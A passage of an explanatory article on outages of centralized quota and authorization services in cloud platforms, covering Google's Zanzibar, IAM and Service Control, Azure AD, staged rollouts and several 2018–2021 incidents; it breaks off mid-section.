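# Outages of centralized quota and authorization policy services in cloud platforms

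## What a central quota and authorization service does

A cloud platform rents out computing over the internet. When a customer's program requests a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on part of a physical one), a database or a stored file, the platform's software must check who is asking (authentication) and what they may do (authorization) before supplying it. The software also checks the request against a quota, which limits how much of a resource a customer or an internal service may use. Large platforms leave these decisions to a central policy service, which works from one set of records for the whole platform.

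*Zanzibar*, a 2019 paper by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues on Google's internal authorization system, argues for centralising because permissions then mean the same thing in every application, applications can embed one another's content without confusion over who may see it, and engineers solve the hard problems of scale once. Centralising also creates a shared dependency, so services with nothing else in common can fail together. On 12 June 2025 a faulty policy record crashed Service Control, Google Cloud's policy service, in regions around the world, according to Google's incident report, which is reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Other providers, including Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and Cloudflare, had related kinds of outages between 2018 and 2026. Some researchers have also proposed AI chips that would check a signed rule or licence before running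 a workload, which could create a similar dependency in hardware.

### One request, from arrival to answer

When an engineer at a retailer asks Google Cloud for a new virtual machine, the request goes through an application programming interface (API), the set of commands by which one program uses another, and carries a token that authenticates the sender. Google Cloud's *Admission Control* describes how services on the company's common infrastructure, which all of Google's own APIs use, should handle such a request. The service first collects the caller's network address, the method, the time, and the headers that contain the token. Because this request involves a particular resource, the service adds the resource's name and type and the permission the action needs. It then sends all of this to Service Control in a call named "check" and must receive an answer before it carries out the operation.

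That single call covers several decisions. Service Control checks whether the retailer's project (the account unit to which Google attaches resources and bills) is in good standing, whether its billing works, and whether the retailer has switched on the virtual machine service. It verifies the token and checks whether the identity behind it holds the required permission, using Google's Identity and Access Management system (IAM), in which customers assign roles to people and programs. It also checks the rules that an organisation's administrators set for everyone under them. For these rules, Google Cloud's *Package google.api.servicecontrol.v2*, a technical reference, requires the calling service to state which project, folder or organisation contains the resource and, for location rules, where the resource will be. An administrator who has restricted the company to European data centres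 can therefore block a machine in Iowa even if the engineer holds the right role.

An empty reply means that the request may proceed. A refusal comes with a reason, and Google Cloud's *Method: services.check* lists more than a dozen, including denied permission, disabled billing and an expired key. The list has separate codes for cases where Service Control could not reach the system that holds the billing status or the project's record. The distinction matters in an outage because an engineer may be unable to get a machine either for lack of permission or because the service cannot look up the permission.

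The service checks quota afterwards in a separate call, which Google Cloud's *Method: services.allocateQuota* describes. The service sends Service Control a customer, a counter and an amount. Service Control adds the amount to the counter if the total stays within the limit. Otherwise, it leaves the counter unchanged and returns an error, and the service rejects the request with HTTP status code 429 (Too Many Requests). If a request draws on several quotas and one of them is exhausted, it consumes none of them.

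According to Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting*, the limit can come from a default, an override by the company that offers the service, or an override by the customer. The provider's override replaces the default, and the customer's override applies only if it is lower than the resulting limit. With a default of 1,000 requests a minute, a provider override of 5,000 and a customer override of 2,000, the effective limit is 2,000. The effective limit therefore depends on records that different people edit at different times.

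If both calls succeed, the service creates the machine. It then makes a third call, "report", which sends Service Control a record of the operation for logs and metrics.

A cloud platform's control plane creates and changes resources, and its data plane does their ongoing work. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane sets the routes. It classes launching a virtual machine as a control plane action. Once running, the machine belongs to the data plane. This split explains why some outages stop customers from starting new machines while existing ones keep running. According to *Static stability*, also from AWS, control planes are statistically more likely to fail, and AWS designs its data planes to keep working with the state they already have. A policy service weakens that protection wherever data plane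 requests, such as reading a stored file through an API, also need a fresh check.

### When no answer comes

If a server crashes or a network link drops before the policy service answers, a system that allows the request fails open, and one that refuses it fails closed.

Google prescribes both, for different checks. For quota, Google Cloud reasons that most customers are below their limits at any moment, so accepting every request for a while does little harm. Refusing every request would turn a fault in the limiter into an outage of the service behind it. Services must therefore ignore server errors from the quota call and not retry it. Service Control regularly returns a small number of artificial errors so that engineers notice if their service has come to rely on the quota call.

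Permission checks can't be as lenient as quota checks. Services that use Zanzibar have to deny access if it cannot confirm an authorization, which Pang and colleagues give as the reason it needs very high availability. The rule for the check call falls between these two. Google Cloud advises callers to reuse each result for 60 seconds, and to rely on old results for much longer if Service Control returns errors. A customer who repeats a request from a minute ago may therefore notice nothing, but a new kind of request has no saved result to use. The lenient rule for quota also doesn't help when the same fault takes down the permission check, because the request fails before its quota matters.

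### Zanzibar's records and how it reads them

Google's IAM ran on Zanzibar when Pang and colleagues described the system in 2019, as did Drive, Photos, Calendar and YouTube. Zanzibar stores each permission as a short statement called a relation tuple, in the form object#relation@user. For example, doc:budget#viewer@42 means that user 42 may view the document "budget". A tuple can also name a group instead of a user, as in doc:budget#viewer@group:finance#member, and groups can contain other groups.

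To decide whether user *U* has relation *R* to object *O*, Zanzibar evaluates a recursive expression:

CHECK(*U*, *O*#*R*) determines whether user *U* has relation *R* to object *O*. It is true if the tuple *O*#*R*@*U* exists, or if a tuple *O*#*R*@*U′* exists where *U′* is a set of users *O′*#*R′* and CHECK(*U*, *U′*) is true.

The service looks for the user directly on the access list, then inside every group on the list, then inside the groups within those. Deep nesting makes this slow, so for the worst cases Google built an index called Leopard, which keeps a flattened list of all the groups beneath each group. The service can then check membership by testing whether any group the user directly belongs to is the group in question or one beneath it. The index speeds up reads but adds work to writes, so an administrator's small edit that adds or deletes one tuple can produce tens of thousands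 of index updates.

Around December 2018, Zanzibar held more than two trillion tuples, close to 100 terabytes, for over 1,500 namespaces (separate sets of permissions, each with its own definitions). More than 10,000 servers answered over ten million queries a second. During a sample week, writes peaked at 25,000 a second and checks at 4.2 million a second.

| Share of ordinary checks | Answered within about |
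|---|---|
| 50% | 3 milliseconds |
| 95% | 11 milliseconds |
| 99% | 20 milliseconds |
| 99.9% | 93 milliseconds |

These figures are weekly peaks for checks that could use data at least ten seconds old, which were about a hundred times as common as the others. A single Drive search can need tens or hundreds of checks before it shows any result, so the engineers paid attention to the slowest check in a thousand. Availability stayed above 99.999% for three years, which by the engineers' calculation means less than two minutes of global downtime a quarter. They measured it by replaying a sample of valid requests and counting an ordinary request as successful if the answer came within five seconds. By that measure, a central policy service can be extremely reliable, and the outages in later years have to be weighed against long periods without incident.

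### Copies in every region

Google keeps complete copies of Zanzibar's data in more than 30 locations because Zanzibar could not reach those speeds from one place. The data can't be divided by region either, since a request for any object may come from anywhere. The copies are stored in Spanner, a database Google built to keep writes in a reliable order across many data centres. Five copies in the eastern and central United States vote on each write, and the result then spreads to the rest.

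Copying access lists creates a risk that Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. For example, Alice might remove Bob from the list of people who may see a document, then ask Charlie to add something confidential to it. If the service checks Bob's next request against a copy of the list from before his removal, he can read the new text. Always consulting the latest list would prevent this, but every check would require slow communication between continents and would fail whenever the links failed.

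Zanzibar solves this by checking access against permissions at least as recent as the content. Spanner timestamps writes in causal order, so Bob's removal, at time *T*₁, has an earlier timestamp than anything that followed from it. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service sends Zanzibar a request to check Charlie's permission to edit. Zanzibar checks the latest data and returns its approval with a token, called a "zookie", that encodes the current time *T*₂, which is later than *T*₁. The document service stores the zookie with the text. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the zookie back, and Zanzibar may use any copy of the permissions at least as recent as *T*₂, which will include Bob's removal.

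The method is efficient because most content is more than a few seconds old, and by then the local copy is recent enough. But if nobody has changed the document since Bob's removal, the stored zookie predates the removal, and Bob may briefly still be able to open the version he could read before. A service that needs the removal to take effect immediately can pass along the zookie from the removal itself.

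Service Control follows the same broad pattern. According to Google's report, as Ventrata reproduced it, each region has its own instance, which reads quota and policy information from a regional store made up of Spanner tables. Google copies the contents of these stores "almost instantly globally", so the instances in all regions in effect read one worldwide table.

Amazon arranges its equivalent somewhat differently. In its guide to IAM resilience, AWS describes one control plane for all its commercial regions, in northern Virginia, where customers edit roles and policies. Each region has an independent data plane that makes authorization decisions using its own read-only copy of those records. If the link to Virginia breaks, customers may be unable to change permissions, but existing ones continue to work. The regional copies protect against losing the control plane, but offer less protection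 against a bad record it has already sent out.

### Why changes have to arrive quickly

Operators want speed mainly so that they can revoke access quickly. When a company dismisses an employee or discovers a stolen key, the old permission is a security risk for as long as it works. Yet the platforms tolerate more delay than their stated aims suggest. Google Cloud estimated in *Access change propagation* in August 2026 that a policy change typically takes two minutes to take effect, and possibly seven or more. Changes to group membership take several minutes and possibly hours. Removing someone from a group generally takes longer than adding them, although a delay in removal is the greater security risk.

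Records are copied around the world in seconds, so the rest of those minutes probably comes from the caches and derived lists between the database row and the final decision. Google Cloud (2020) described IAM's permissions as "heavily cached", with one process updating them in real time and another in batches. If the real-time process falls too far behind, IAM serves old data. Service Control's callers need to allow for a further delay of about 60 seconds.

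Quota is the other reason for speed. *Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, gives the example of an internal service with 10,000 processors worldwide. Gmail and Calendar may each use up to 4,000 of them, Android 3,000 and Google+ 2,000. Those limits add up to 13,000 because the owner expects that customers will not all reach their limits at once. The arrangement works only if each limit applies to a customer's total use across all data centres. If ten data centres each enforced a limit of 4,000, Gmail could claim 40,000 processors, four times the supply. If each enforced a limit of 400, a busy data centre would reject Gmail's requests while Gmail's allowance in the others went unused.

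A central quota service has to add up usage worldwide as it happens. Checking every request against a central counter would be too slow, and Uber rejected that design for its services, which handle hundreds of millions of requests a second across several regions. Google instead collects usage from all server processes in real time and sends each one a working limit.

This is a good argument for moving counts quickly, but a weaker one for moving limits at the same speed. Limits seldom change, and if a new one took an hour to reach every region, the usual result would be a customer waiting for extra capacity. A system that sends limits, counts and revocations through the same fast channel treats all of them as urgent, although only some need to arrive quickly.

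### Code, configuration and policy data

Google's *Canarying Releases* attributes a majority of the company's incidents to new programs or new configuration. The standard defence is a staged rollout, which releases a change to a small part of a system first and widens it only if no fault appears. The first part is called the canary, and engineers compare it with the rest. If a new version fails 20% of requests and the canary receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail while engineers find the fault. Engineers can also use a feature flag, a setting that keeps new code switched off until someone enables it, usually group by group, so that installing the code and using it are separate steps.

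How much protection this gives depends on what is changing, and a policy service takes in three kinds of change by different routes.

| Change | What it is in Zanzibar or Service Control | How it reaches the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | The program that evaluates checks | A new version, installed region by region |
| Configuration | Definitions and settings, such as "editors may also view"; a typical Zanzibar file has about 500 lines | Zanzibar's servers load it at startup and keep watching for changes |
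| Policy data | Individual permissions, quota limits and policy records | Database copying to every region, often within seconds |

The boundary between settings and data is partly a matter of convention. An administrator enters a quota limit as a setting, and a database then copies it as data. Safety depends on how a change is distributed, because changes distributed as data usually bypass the checks that engineers built for code.

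Rolling out code in stages does not make up for copying records to every region within seconds, because a staged rollout runs the new program only against the records that exist at the time. Suppose the new version can handle an extra field in a quota record, but no record has the field yet. The code for that field does not run in the canary region or any later region, and every measurement looks healthy. Two weeks later, someone writes the first record with the field and leaves it blank by mistake. The record reaches every region within seconds, and servers everywhere run that code for the first time. If the code cannot handle a blank field, the program goes into a crash loop, in which it crashes, restarts, reads the same record and crashes again. Service Control failed in essentially this way in June 2025.

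A larger or longer canary would not have caught such a fault, because the test lacked the record and ordinary traffic does not supply one. Once the record has spread, engineers also have no untouched region to compare with. Google includes data among the things a canary should test. To test data here, engineers would have to hold a new record back from most regions while they watched the first region, or write trial records, including some with blanks and errors, while the code was still in its own canary.

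Trial records take only effort, but holding records back can do harm, depending on what they contain. Delaying a quota limit does little harm, but if a permission revocation is delayed, a dismissed employee who is locked out in the first region can still get in through the last region to receive the change.

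## 2018 to September 2020: changes that escaped staged rollout

By 2018 the large cloud companies knew that most of their outages began with their own changes. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which covers thousands of outages from 2010 to 2017, lists new programs as the trigger for 37% of them, new configuration for 31% and hardware for 2%. Engineers generally believed that releasing each change gradually, with automatic checks at every stage, would keep the harm from a bad one local.

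Google ran many of those checks through a shared system that Davidovič and Beyer described in *Canary Analysis Service* (2018). After releasing a change to a canary, a rollout tool queries the service, which checks measures such as crashes and failed requests and returns "pass" or "fail". The tool then continues, reverses the change or alerts an engineer. The service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day, including programs, configuration and new data sets. Davidovič and Beyer estimated that it had probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they found noticeably more outages among teams that did not use it. That comparison is only suggestive, since teams that adopt such a tool may also be more careful in other ways.

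They also recorded how changes could get past the service. Some engineers distrusted a failing verdict and released a broken version anyway. Because the service learned what was normal from earlier releases, an engineer who kept retrying a dangerous change could eventually train it to pass that change. The service returned a third verdict, "none", when its infrastructure was down, and what happened next depended on how the rollout tool handled that verdict.

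Microsoft had a similar system for its Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices*, central policies rather than developers determined how fast a change could spread. The policies imposed a waiting period at each stage so that the new version would run under both morning office traffic and evening gaming traffic. *Advancing Azure Active Directory availability* (Abdo, 2019) describes how Microsoft applied this to Azure Active Directory (Azure AD), which then handled about 30 billion sign-ins a day for Microsoft's own products and customers' applications. A change took more than a week to spread, and engineers could return to the last healthy version at any point. As a final safeguard, Microsoft was dividing users among 50 isolated groups of servers, up from five, so that any failure would affect at most about 2% of users.

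### June 2018: a rejected change goes out anyway

On 27 June 2018, Google Cloud customers could not list or search their projects for 51 minutes. The search system behind those lists checks with a central authorization server that the user may see each result. Google's engineers changed the search system's configuration, which added a new field to each check. The authorization server was not yet configured to accept that field from the search system, so the searches failed.

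According to Google Cloud's *Identity and Access Management Incident #18001* (2018), the engineers released the change at 12:26 (Pacific time, as for the other Google outages below). The automatic validation system found a high error rate and rejected it, as intended. At about 14:16, someone made an unrelated change to the same search system. This triggered a bug that switched off validation, and its release also included the configuration rejected two hours earlier. Without validation, both changes reached production, and customers began to see failures at 14:21.

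The rejection had stopped one release, but the faulty configuration remained in place and could be included in the next. Automatic alerts reached several engineering teams within minutes, and the teams ended the outage at 15:11 by reverting the configuration. Customers' virtual machines and other resources kept running, but Google Cloud estimated at the time that the outage affected about 75% of customers.

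In an earlier Google outage, in April 2016, the canary test also worked, but the connection between the test and the release failed. The blog post *Google Cloud Status* (2016) quotes the company's account, in which a canary at a single site correctly identified a new configuration as unsafe. A second bug kept that result from reaching the system that distributed the configuration. Without the result, the system treated the configuration as valid and began the wider release.

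### March 2020: a valid update that was too large

The outage of 26 March 2020 began when an error-free bulk update to group memberships in IAM, Google Cloud's permission system, expanded into far more permission changes than Google had expected. Pang and colleagues had found that a single edit in Zanzibar can set off tens of thousands of index updates because groups can be nested. At 10,000 updates per edit, changing 1,000 memberships would produce ten million updates. Google Cloud did not publish the actual numbers for March, but the changes arrived faster than IAM could apply them and formed a large backlog.

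IAM's cache servers keep permissions in memory to answer requests quickly. A hidden fault made them run out of memory as they processed the backlog, and requests to IAM began to time out.

Errors came in bursts over about three and a half hours, starting at 16:14. At 17:34 engineers restarted the cache servers with more memory, which ended the first burst. Errors appeared in other regions at 18:49, and engineers applied similar measures there, ending the second burst by 19:42. Google acknowledged that its emergency rollouts temporarily made the problem worse in various regions, and error rates reached 100% in places as the measures spread.

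During the first restart, the engineers also changed a setting so that IAM servers could use a snapshot taken before the bulk update. This restored service because most permissions had not changed since the snapshot, but people whose access came through a group kept the access recorded in it. Group permissions were about four hours out of date when the incident began and up to nine hours out of date at 21:13. The engineers brought the last region up to date at 05:55 the next morning, almost 14 hours after the incident began.

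During that time, people removed from a group could have kept the group's permissions, and new members could have lacked them. People who held roles directly had correct permissions throughout. Google in effect accepted a limited security risk to keep its customers' systems working. That was probably the right choice for most customers, but a company that had dismissed an employee that afternoon might have preferred errors to outdated permissions.

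Customers had more trouble creating resources than using existing ones. In the affected regions, about 70% of attempts to start new jobs in Dataflow, a data-processing service, failed. Nobody could create a pipeline in Data Fusion, another data service, until 07:00 the next day. Healthy Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run packaged programs) kept working. Existing resources were affected where they needed fresh permission checks. On App Engine, which hosts web applications, sites with access control timed out more often, while public sites kept serving visitors.

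A staged rollout might well have missed this fault. If engineers had first released 1% of the membership changes, the cache servers would have faced roughly 1% of the backlog and could probably have handled it. In its guidance on canaries, Google warns that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load. It also warns that a canary often shares databases and other systems with the servers around it, so a problem in one can affect the other. Limiting how fast permission changes entered the system would have suited the problem better. Engineers could have split the update into batches and waited for the backlog to clear after each one.

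### April 2020: a type of change that skipped the canary

IAM failed again 13 days later, this time because of a configuration change. Engineers usually edit Zanzibar's existing namespaces, and those edits go through a series of canary steps. On 8 April 2020 they added a new namespace, which is a rare change. According to Google's final report, a hidden flaw in the release system let this change skip the canary steps and spread quickly around the world.

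Zanzibar's servers load new configuration continuously, so there was little to stop the configuration from spreading once it was released. Pang and colleagues had designed the servers to keep working if they lost contact with the configuration store, but this did not protect them from a faulty configuration they had already received.

From 06:48 to 07:42, every internal request to IAM failed. Those 54 minutes are more than 27 times the global downtime Zanzibar's engineers had calculated for a whole quarter, although their figure is for Zanzibar, not IAM.

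Two further problems outlasted the original fault. Customers' programs retried their failed requests, and the volume of retries triggered protective limits on IAM's public API, so some callers kept receiving errors after the internal service had recovered. The outage also disrupted high-availability databases, which switch to a standby copy when the main one fails. Some of these switches, called failovers, got stuck partway, which prolonged the outage for the affected customers.

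The outage also affected the public. DatacenterDynamics' *Google Cloud suffers brief outage bringing down Gmail, Snapchat and Nest* listed about 20 affected Google Cloud services. It gave the start time as 07:35, Google's first estimate, which was 47 minutes too late.

GitLab's incident log, *Google Cloud Platform Issue* (2020), shows how little information users had during the outage. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, received its first alert at 07:01, and at 07:27 its engineers suspected that they had exceeded a quota. They saw their systems recover at 07:42, and Google updated its public status page at 07:47. GitLab's engineers confirmed IAM as the cause only at 07:54, after the errors had largely stopped. Over a 75-minute period around the outage, average availability was 100% for GitLab's code repositories, 73% for its website and 43% for its registry of packaged programs,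 which depends on Google's storage service.

### September 2020: a test update reaches all of Azure AD

On 28 September 2020, Microsoft prepared an Azure AD update for a group of test servers that held no customer data. Azure AD releases normally pass through five groups of servers, called rings, over several days, starting with the test ring, then a ring that serves only Microsoft's staff, and then general production. This update went to all five rings at once and caused the service's back-end programs to crash on startup.

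Microsoft explained the failure in its root cause analysis, *RCA* (2020), and MSPoweruser reprinted the English text in *Microsoft posts root cause analysis for this week's big Microsoft 365 login* (2020). Each release has metadata that includes the ring it is meant for. A hidden defect prevented the rollout system from interpreting this metadata correctly, so it targeted every ring instead of only the test ring.

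People who had already signed in were less likely to notice the outage. For others, the share of sign-in requests that succeeded varied greatly by location.

| Region | Share of sign-in requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Europe | 81% |
| Americas | 17%, rising to 37% shortly before the repair |
| Asia | 72% for the first two hours, then as low as 32% as the working day began |
| Australia | 37% |

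These results are far from the 2% ceiling that Abdo described nine months earlier. Isolating groups of servers can contain a fault that starts in one group, but it does not help when a shared rollout system installs the same faulty program in every group.

Microsoft's monitoring detected the problem within five minutes, but engineers needed almost three hours to restore normal service for most customers.

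| Time (UTC) | Minutes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21:25 to 22:02 | 37 | Engineers looked for the cause, added capacity and moved some work to a backup sign-in system |
| 22:02 to 22:47 | 45 | They started the automatic rollback, which failed |
| 22:47 to 23:59 | 72 | They changed the configuration by hand, without using the rollout system |
| 23:59 to 00:23 | 24 | Enough servers became healthy to restore normal service |

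The automatic rollback failed because it relied on the same metadata that the defect had corrupted. The two middle stages took 117 of the 178 minutes. The defect explains much of the delay, but not all, because even a working rollback would have taken some of that time.

CRN's *Six Things To Know About the Latest Microsoft Cloud Outage* quoted Microsoft's preliminary finding of "three separate and unrelated issues": a bug in the update, an error in the rollout tool and a bug in the rollback mechanism. In the final review, one defect in the rollout system accounted for both the wrong target and the failed rollback. The revision matters because safeguards that share a dependency are more likely to fail together. If each of three independent safeguards fails once in 100 uses, all three fail together once in a million. If two of them depend on the same record, one corrupted record can defeat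 both, and the odds rise to about one in 10,000.

Some services stayed up, including the one that gives Azure virtual machines and Kubernetes clusters their own identities so that programs can sign in without a person. Its availability averaged 99.8%, which Microsoft credited to resilience measures already in place.

### When the release system fails open

In three outages, faults in the release system let a change through, and the system in effect failed open. In June 2018, Google's system released the search configuration because validation was switched off. In April 2020, new namespaces bypassed the canary steps and were released everywhere. In September 2020, Microsoft's system could not identify the right ring and released the change to all of them. A release system that failed closed would probably have stopped each rollout until an engineer intervened.

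Companies have a reason to allow unchecked releases, because a broken validator that blocked every change would also block its own repair. Microsoft keeps the ability to change all of Azure at once for urgent security fixes and for repairs whose benefit outweighs the risk. But none of these three changes was an emergency. The companies could have required engineers to request the unchecked route explicitly, which would have added a short delay.

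The March outage needs a different remedy because the release system had nothing to detect. The membership update was valid and IAM accepted it as ordinary data, but its volume caused the damage. Of the triggers that Google counted, the update most resembles changes in user behaviour (9% of outages) or capacity problems (5%). Even a perfect canary system for programs and configuration would prevent few outages in those categories.

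Each of the four outages depended on a fault that normal work had not exposed. A successful release shows that the usual route works, but not what happens when validation is off or the rollout system misreads its instructions. To learn that, engineers have to create those conditions deliberately, for example by submitting a change they know to be bad or practising a rollback with damaged metadata.

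These outages do not refute the belief in gradual release. If Google's canary service kept up the pace that Davidovič and Beyer reported, it judged more than 100 million changes between the outages of June 2018 and April 2020. The few that escaped are little evidence of how many bad changes it caught. They suggest, however, that staged rollout turns many bad releases into small incidents, while a fault in the rollout system can expose every customer to a bad change at once.

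### What Google and Microsoft promised

Each company published a list of repairs.

| Outage | To prevent a repeat | To limit or shorten another outage |
|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2018 | Fix the bug that disabled validation; improve the process for changes that involve several systems; improve tests and alerts before production | None listed |
| Google, March 2020 | Make cache servers able to handle bulk updates; reduce their memory use and add protections | Allow emergency settings without a restart; rebuild permission data more often, in parallel |
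| Google, April 2020 | Send new namespaces through several canary stages over multiple days | Reverse such changes automatically if problems appear |
| Microsoft, September 2020 | Fix the defect; add further protections to the rollout system | Restore the last known good metadata during a rollback; practise rollbacks more often; extend backup sign-in to all key services; notify customers within 15 minutes |

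Google's 2018 list addressed the bug that had disabled validation, but it did not mention keeping a rejected change out of the next release. Less than two years later, a different flaw let another change skip the canary. Microsoft's list also covered recovery. By the time it published the review, the company had fixed the defect and changed the rollback system so that it would restore good metadata.

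The larger repairs were still unfinished when Azure AD failed again in March 2021. Microsoft reported that the second phase of its rollout protections would not be complete until the middle of that year, and it expected the finished work to prevent both types of outage. Microsoft had expanded the backup sign-in system by then, but it did not help. The system could issue the tokens that prove a user's identity, but the failure affected the step that checks them.

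Later evidence leaves it unclear whether Google's March 2020 repairs worked. Google Cloud's *Service Health* incident list includes worldwide delays in applying IAM policies and group memberships on 5 June 2022, which lasted 3 hours and 57 minutes. The list gives no cause, so the delays may have been unrelated to bulk updates.

Gaps in staged rollout were still causing outages in 2026. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, a temporary pause on network gateway updates expired on 30 September that year. Microsoft had designed the updates to roll out gradually, but many resumed within a short period and overloaded the system that manages the gateways.

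## December 2020 to 2021: automatic enforcement acting on false data

Staged rollout covers changes that engineers release, but cloud platforms also make many changes automatically. Programs lower unused quotas, delete old keys and rewrite access lists, using figures and labels from other systems. If this data is false, a program can cut off a healthy service while working as designed. Google's sign-in system failed this way in December 2020, and some internal permissions at Google disappeared in a similar way in May 2021. Between those dates, Google and Microsoft each had an outage in which the automation mishandled correct data, so better checks on the data could have helped only in December and May.

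| Outage | Data | What the automation did | How engineers reversed it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 14 December 2020 | False | Cut a storage quota | Switched off quota enforcement | 47 minutes |
| Google, 12 February 2021 | Correct | Retried old network operations and stalled | Restarted the network control plane | 4 hours 4 minutes |
| Microsoft, 15 March 2021 | Correct | Removed a key marked to be kept | Restored the list of keys, then cleared faulty copies | 14 hours 25 minutes |
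| Google, 20 May 2021 | Incomplete | Deleted group memberships | Restored memberships, partly by hand | 10 hours 45 minutes |

### 14 December 2020: a busy service with no recorded usage

Google's User ID Service keeps a unique identifier for every Google account and handles the credentials that keep people signed in, such as cookies and OAuth tokens (which let a program act for a user without the password). Gmail, YouTube and Google Cloud depend on it. An automated system manages the storage quota for the service's database.

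In October 2020, Google was moving its User ID Service to a new quota system. According to Google's incident report, excerpted in SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), a change registered the service with the new system but left parts of the old one in place, and these reported the service's usage as 0. Press accounts from The Interface (2020) and Bergen and Grant's *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system* (2020) instead describe a move to new storage, but Google's report refers to the system that limits storage. The database probably had enough storage, since it recovered once engineers stopped enforcing the limit.

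The false zero did no harm at first because a grace period delayed enforcement. When the period ended on 14 December, the service failed in four steps:

1. The quota system lowered the database's storage limit to suit the usage on record.
2. The database keeps several copies of its data, which agree on each change through a protocol called Paxos. One copy, the leader, coordinates the writes, and the lower limit stopped it from writing.
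3. Within minutes, most reads returned data that counted as outdated.
4. The User ID Service rejects requests when it detects outdated data, so Google could no longer confirm who anyone was.

The rejection rule exists for security, because an outdated record might show a stolen session as valid after its owner has cancelled it. The rule probably prevented little harm here. Nobody could cancel a session while the leader could not write, so the outdated records were still the newest. But a server reading one copy cannot easily tell whether the database has had no new writes or the copy has missed some. Google's engineers had made the opposite choice for IAM in March 2020, restoring service with permissions that were hours old.

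GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020) combines Google's timeline with GitLab's own, and The Interface quotes the time at which sign-in failed.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:43 | The quota system cut the limit, and the leader stopped writing |
| 11:46 | Credential and account lookups began to fail for all Google accounts |
| 12:08 | Engineers identified the cause and a possible fix |
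| 12:22 | They switched off quota enforcement in one data centre |
| 12:27 | They switched it off in all the others |
| 12:33 | Error rates returned to normal |

The engineers needed 22 minutes to find the cause and another 14 to begin the repair. IT World Canada reported that the outage had also disabled some of Google's internal tools. This may explain part of the delay. The engineers tried the repair in one data centre for five minutes before applying it everywhere, a precaution apparently not taken with the quota cut.

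Nearly all requests that needed a signed-in user returned server errors, and every Google Workspace application that required sign-in was down. In some services, requests from programs were less affected than requests from people. About 4% of requests to the control plane of Google's Kubernetes service failed, and about 15% of requests to Google Cloud Storage had problems. A much higher share of GitLab's storage requests had problems, because almost all of them used signed links, which Google had to authenticate. GitLab's engineers could not report the problem through Google's support system because it also required them to sign in.

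A few uploads remained broken after the outage. Fewer than 1% of storage clients that tried to finish an interrupted upload received a retryable error code, even though no retry could succeed.

### Why the safety checks let a zero through

Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they "did not cover the scenario of zero reported load for a single service", according to the report as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*. The quoted passages do not explain the gap. One likely reason is that zero reported load can be normal. A retired service uses nothing, and reclaiming its quota is a main purpose of the automation.

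The words "single service" also suggest that the checks looked for many services reporting zero at once, which would indicate broken monitoring. If Google had 10,000 services, one false zero would raise the share reporting zero by 0.01 percentage points. An alarm based on that share would not go off, even if every other service used the affected one for sign-in.

A safeguard that refuses any limit below current usage would also have failed if it relied on the same figure. Suppose a database holds 80 terabytes under a limit of 100, but its recorded usage is 0. The safeguard would accept a new limit of 10 terabytes. To catch the mistake, the program would need a second measurement from a different source, such as the size of the files on disk or the number of requests the service was answering.

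Falzone and Sloss (2024), two leaders of Google's reliability engineering, describe a very similar outage in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*. They date it to 2021 and do not name the service, so it may have been a separate event. A program called the quota "rightsizer" lowers the quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its allowance. It received a false usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The figure came from several data collectors and complicated arithmetic. Engineers had worked hard on how the rightsizer calculated new quotas, but they understood less well how it got its usage figures. Falzone and Sloss found the same imbalance in other Google systems.

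They recommend a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, part of a safety framework that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts list every action that a controlling program can take and ask when each would be unsafe. Lowering a quota is unsafe if the service needs more than the new amount. The analysts then look for four ways in which this could happen:

- The controlling program makes a wrong decision.
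- It receives false feedback, or none.
- Its instruction never arrives.
- The system that receives the instruction acts wrongly.

False feedback caused the December outage. The program that cut the quota was working, so a review that looked only for a broken component could have missed the danger. Falzone and Sloss report that each analysis took some engineer-weeks and that the analyses together found hundreds of dangerous scenarios. They advocate the method and do not estimate how many outages it has prevented, so its effect on reliability is hard to judge.

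### What a grace period protects against

A grace period works well against temporary errors. If a data collector breaks for a day and reports 0, a rule that requires 30 days of low usage before a quota cut prevents the bad reading from triggering one. The delay also helps if the service's owners learn of the planned cut and object. It offers almost no protection against a persistent error that nobody knows about, because the figure will still be false when the grace period ends.

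In the outage that Falzone and Sloss describe, the system delayed the quota cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but sent no warning that the cut was pending. If there is a 5% chance each day that someone finds the error, the chance of finding it within 60 days is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the chance within 60 days is about 6%, and doubling the grace period to 120 days raises it only to 11%. Warning the service's owners would probably raise the chance of finding the error more than the extra 60 days would.

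A grace period can also keep a staged rollout from revealing a fault. Google's failure in December came six to eleven weeks after its change in October. An engineer who moved one service to the new quota system and saw no errors for a week would have concluded that the migration was safe. A canary is useful only if engineers watch it for longer than the grace period or shorten the period for the test. They can also have the new system calculate quotas without enforcing them. In October, such a trial might have shown on the first day that the new system would drastically cut the quota of one of Google's most important services.

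When the grace period ended, Google's automation could also have lowered the limit in small steps, or in one data centre first, so that a shortage appeared while most of the service still worked.

Some of Google's promised repairs took this approach. According to IT World Canada, Google planned to review its quota automation to prevent fast global changes and improve its alerts to detect wrong configurations sooner. It also planned to make the account database more resilient to failed writes, limit the effect of User ID failures on the data planes of its cloud services, and improve the tools for informing customers when an outage affects Google's internal systems. IT World Canada's list does not mention warning a service's owners before a quota cut, although the improved alerts might have included such warnings.

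After the review, quota rules could still spread quickly by at least one route. In June 2025, a policy change with blank fields reached all regions within seconds, according to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes.

### February 2021: a correct quota change stalls the network

On Friday 12 February 2021, Google was handling routine requests to change customers' quotas for peering, which connects one private network in the cloud to another. For some network quotas, Google's system refuses new requests that exceed the quota and also automatically removes resources if someone lowers it. If someone raises the quota, the system retries operations that it had rejected for lack of quota.

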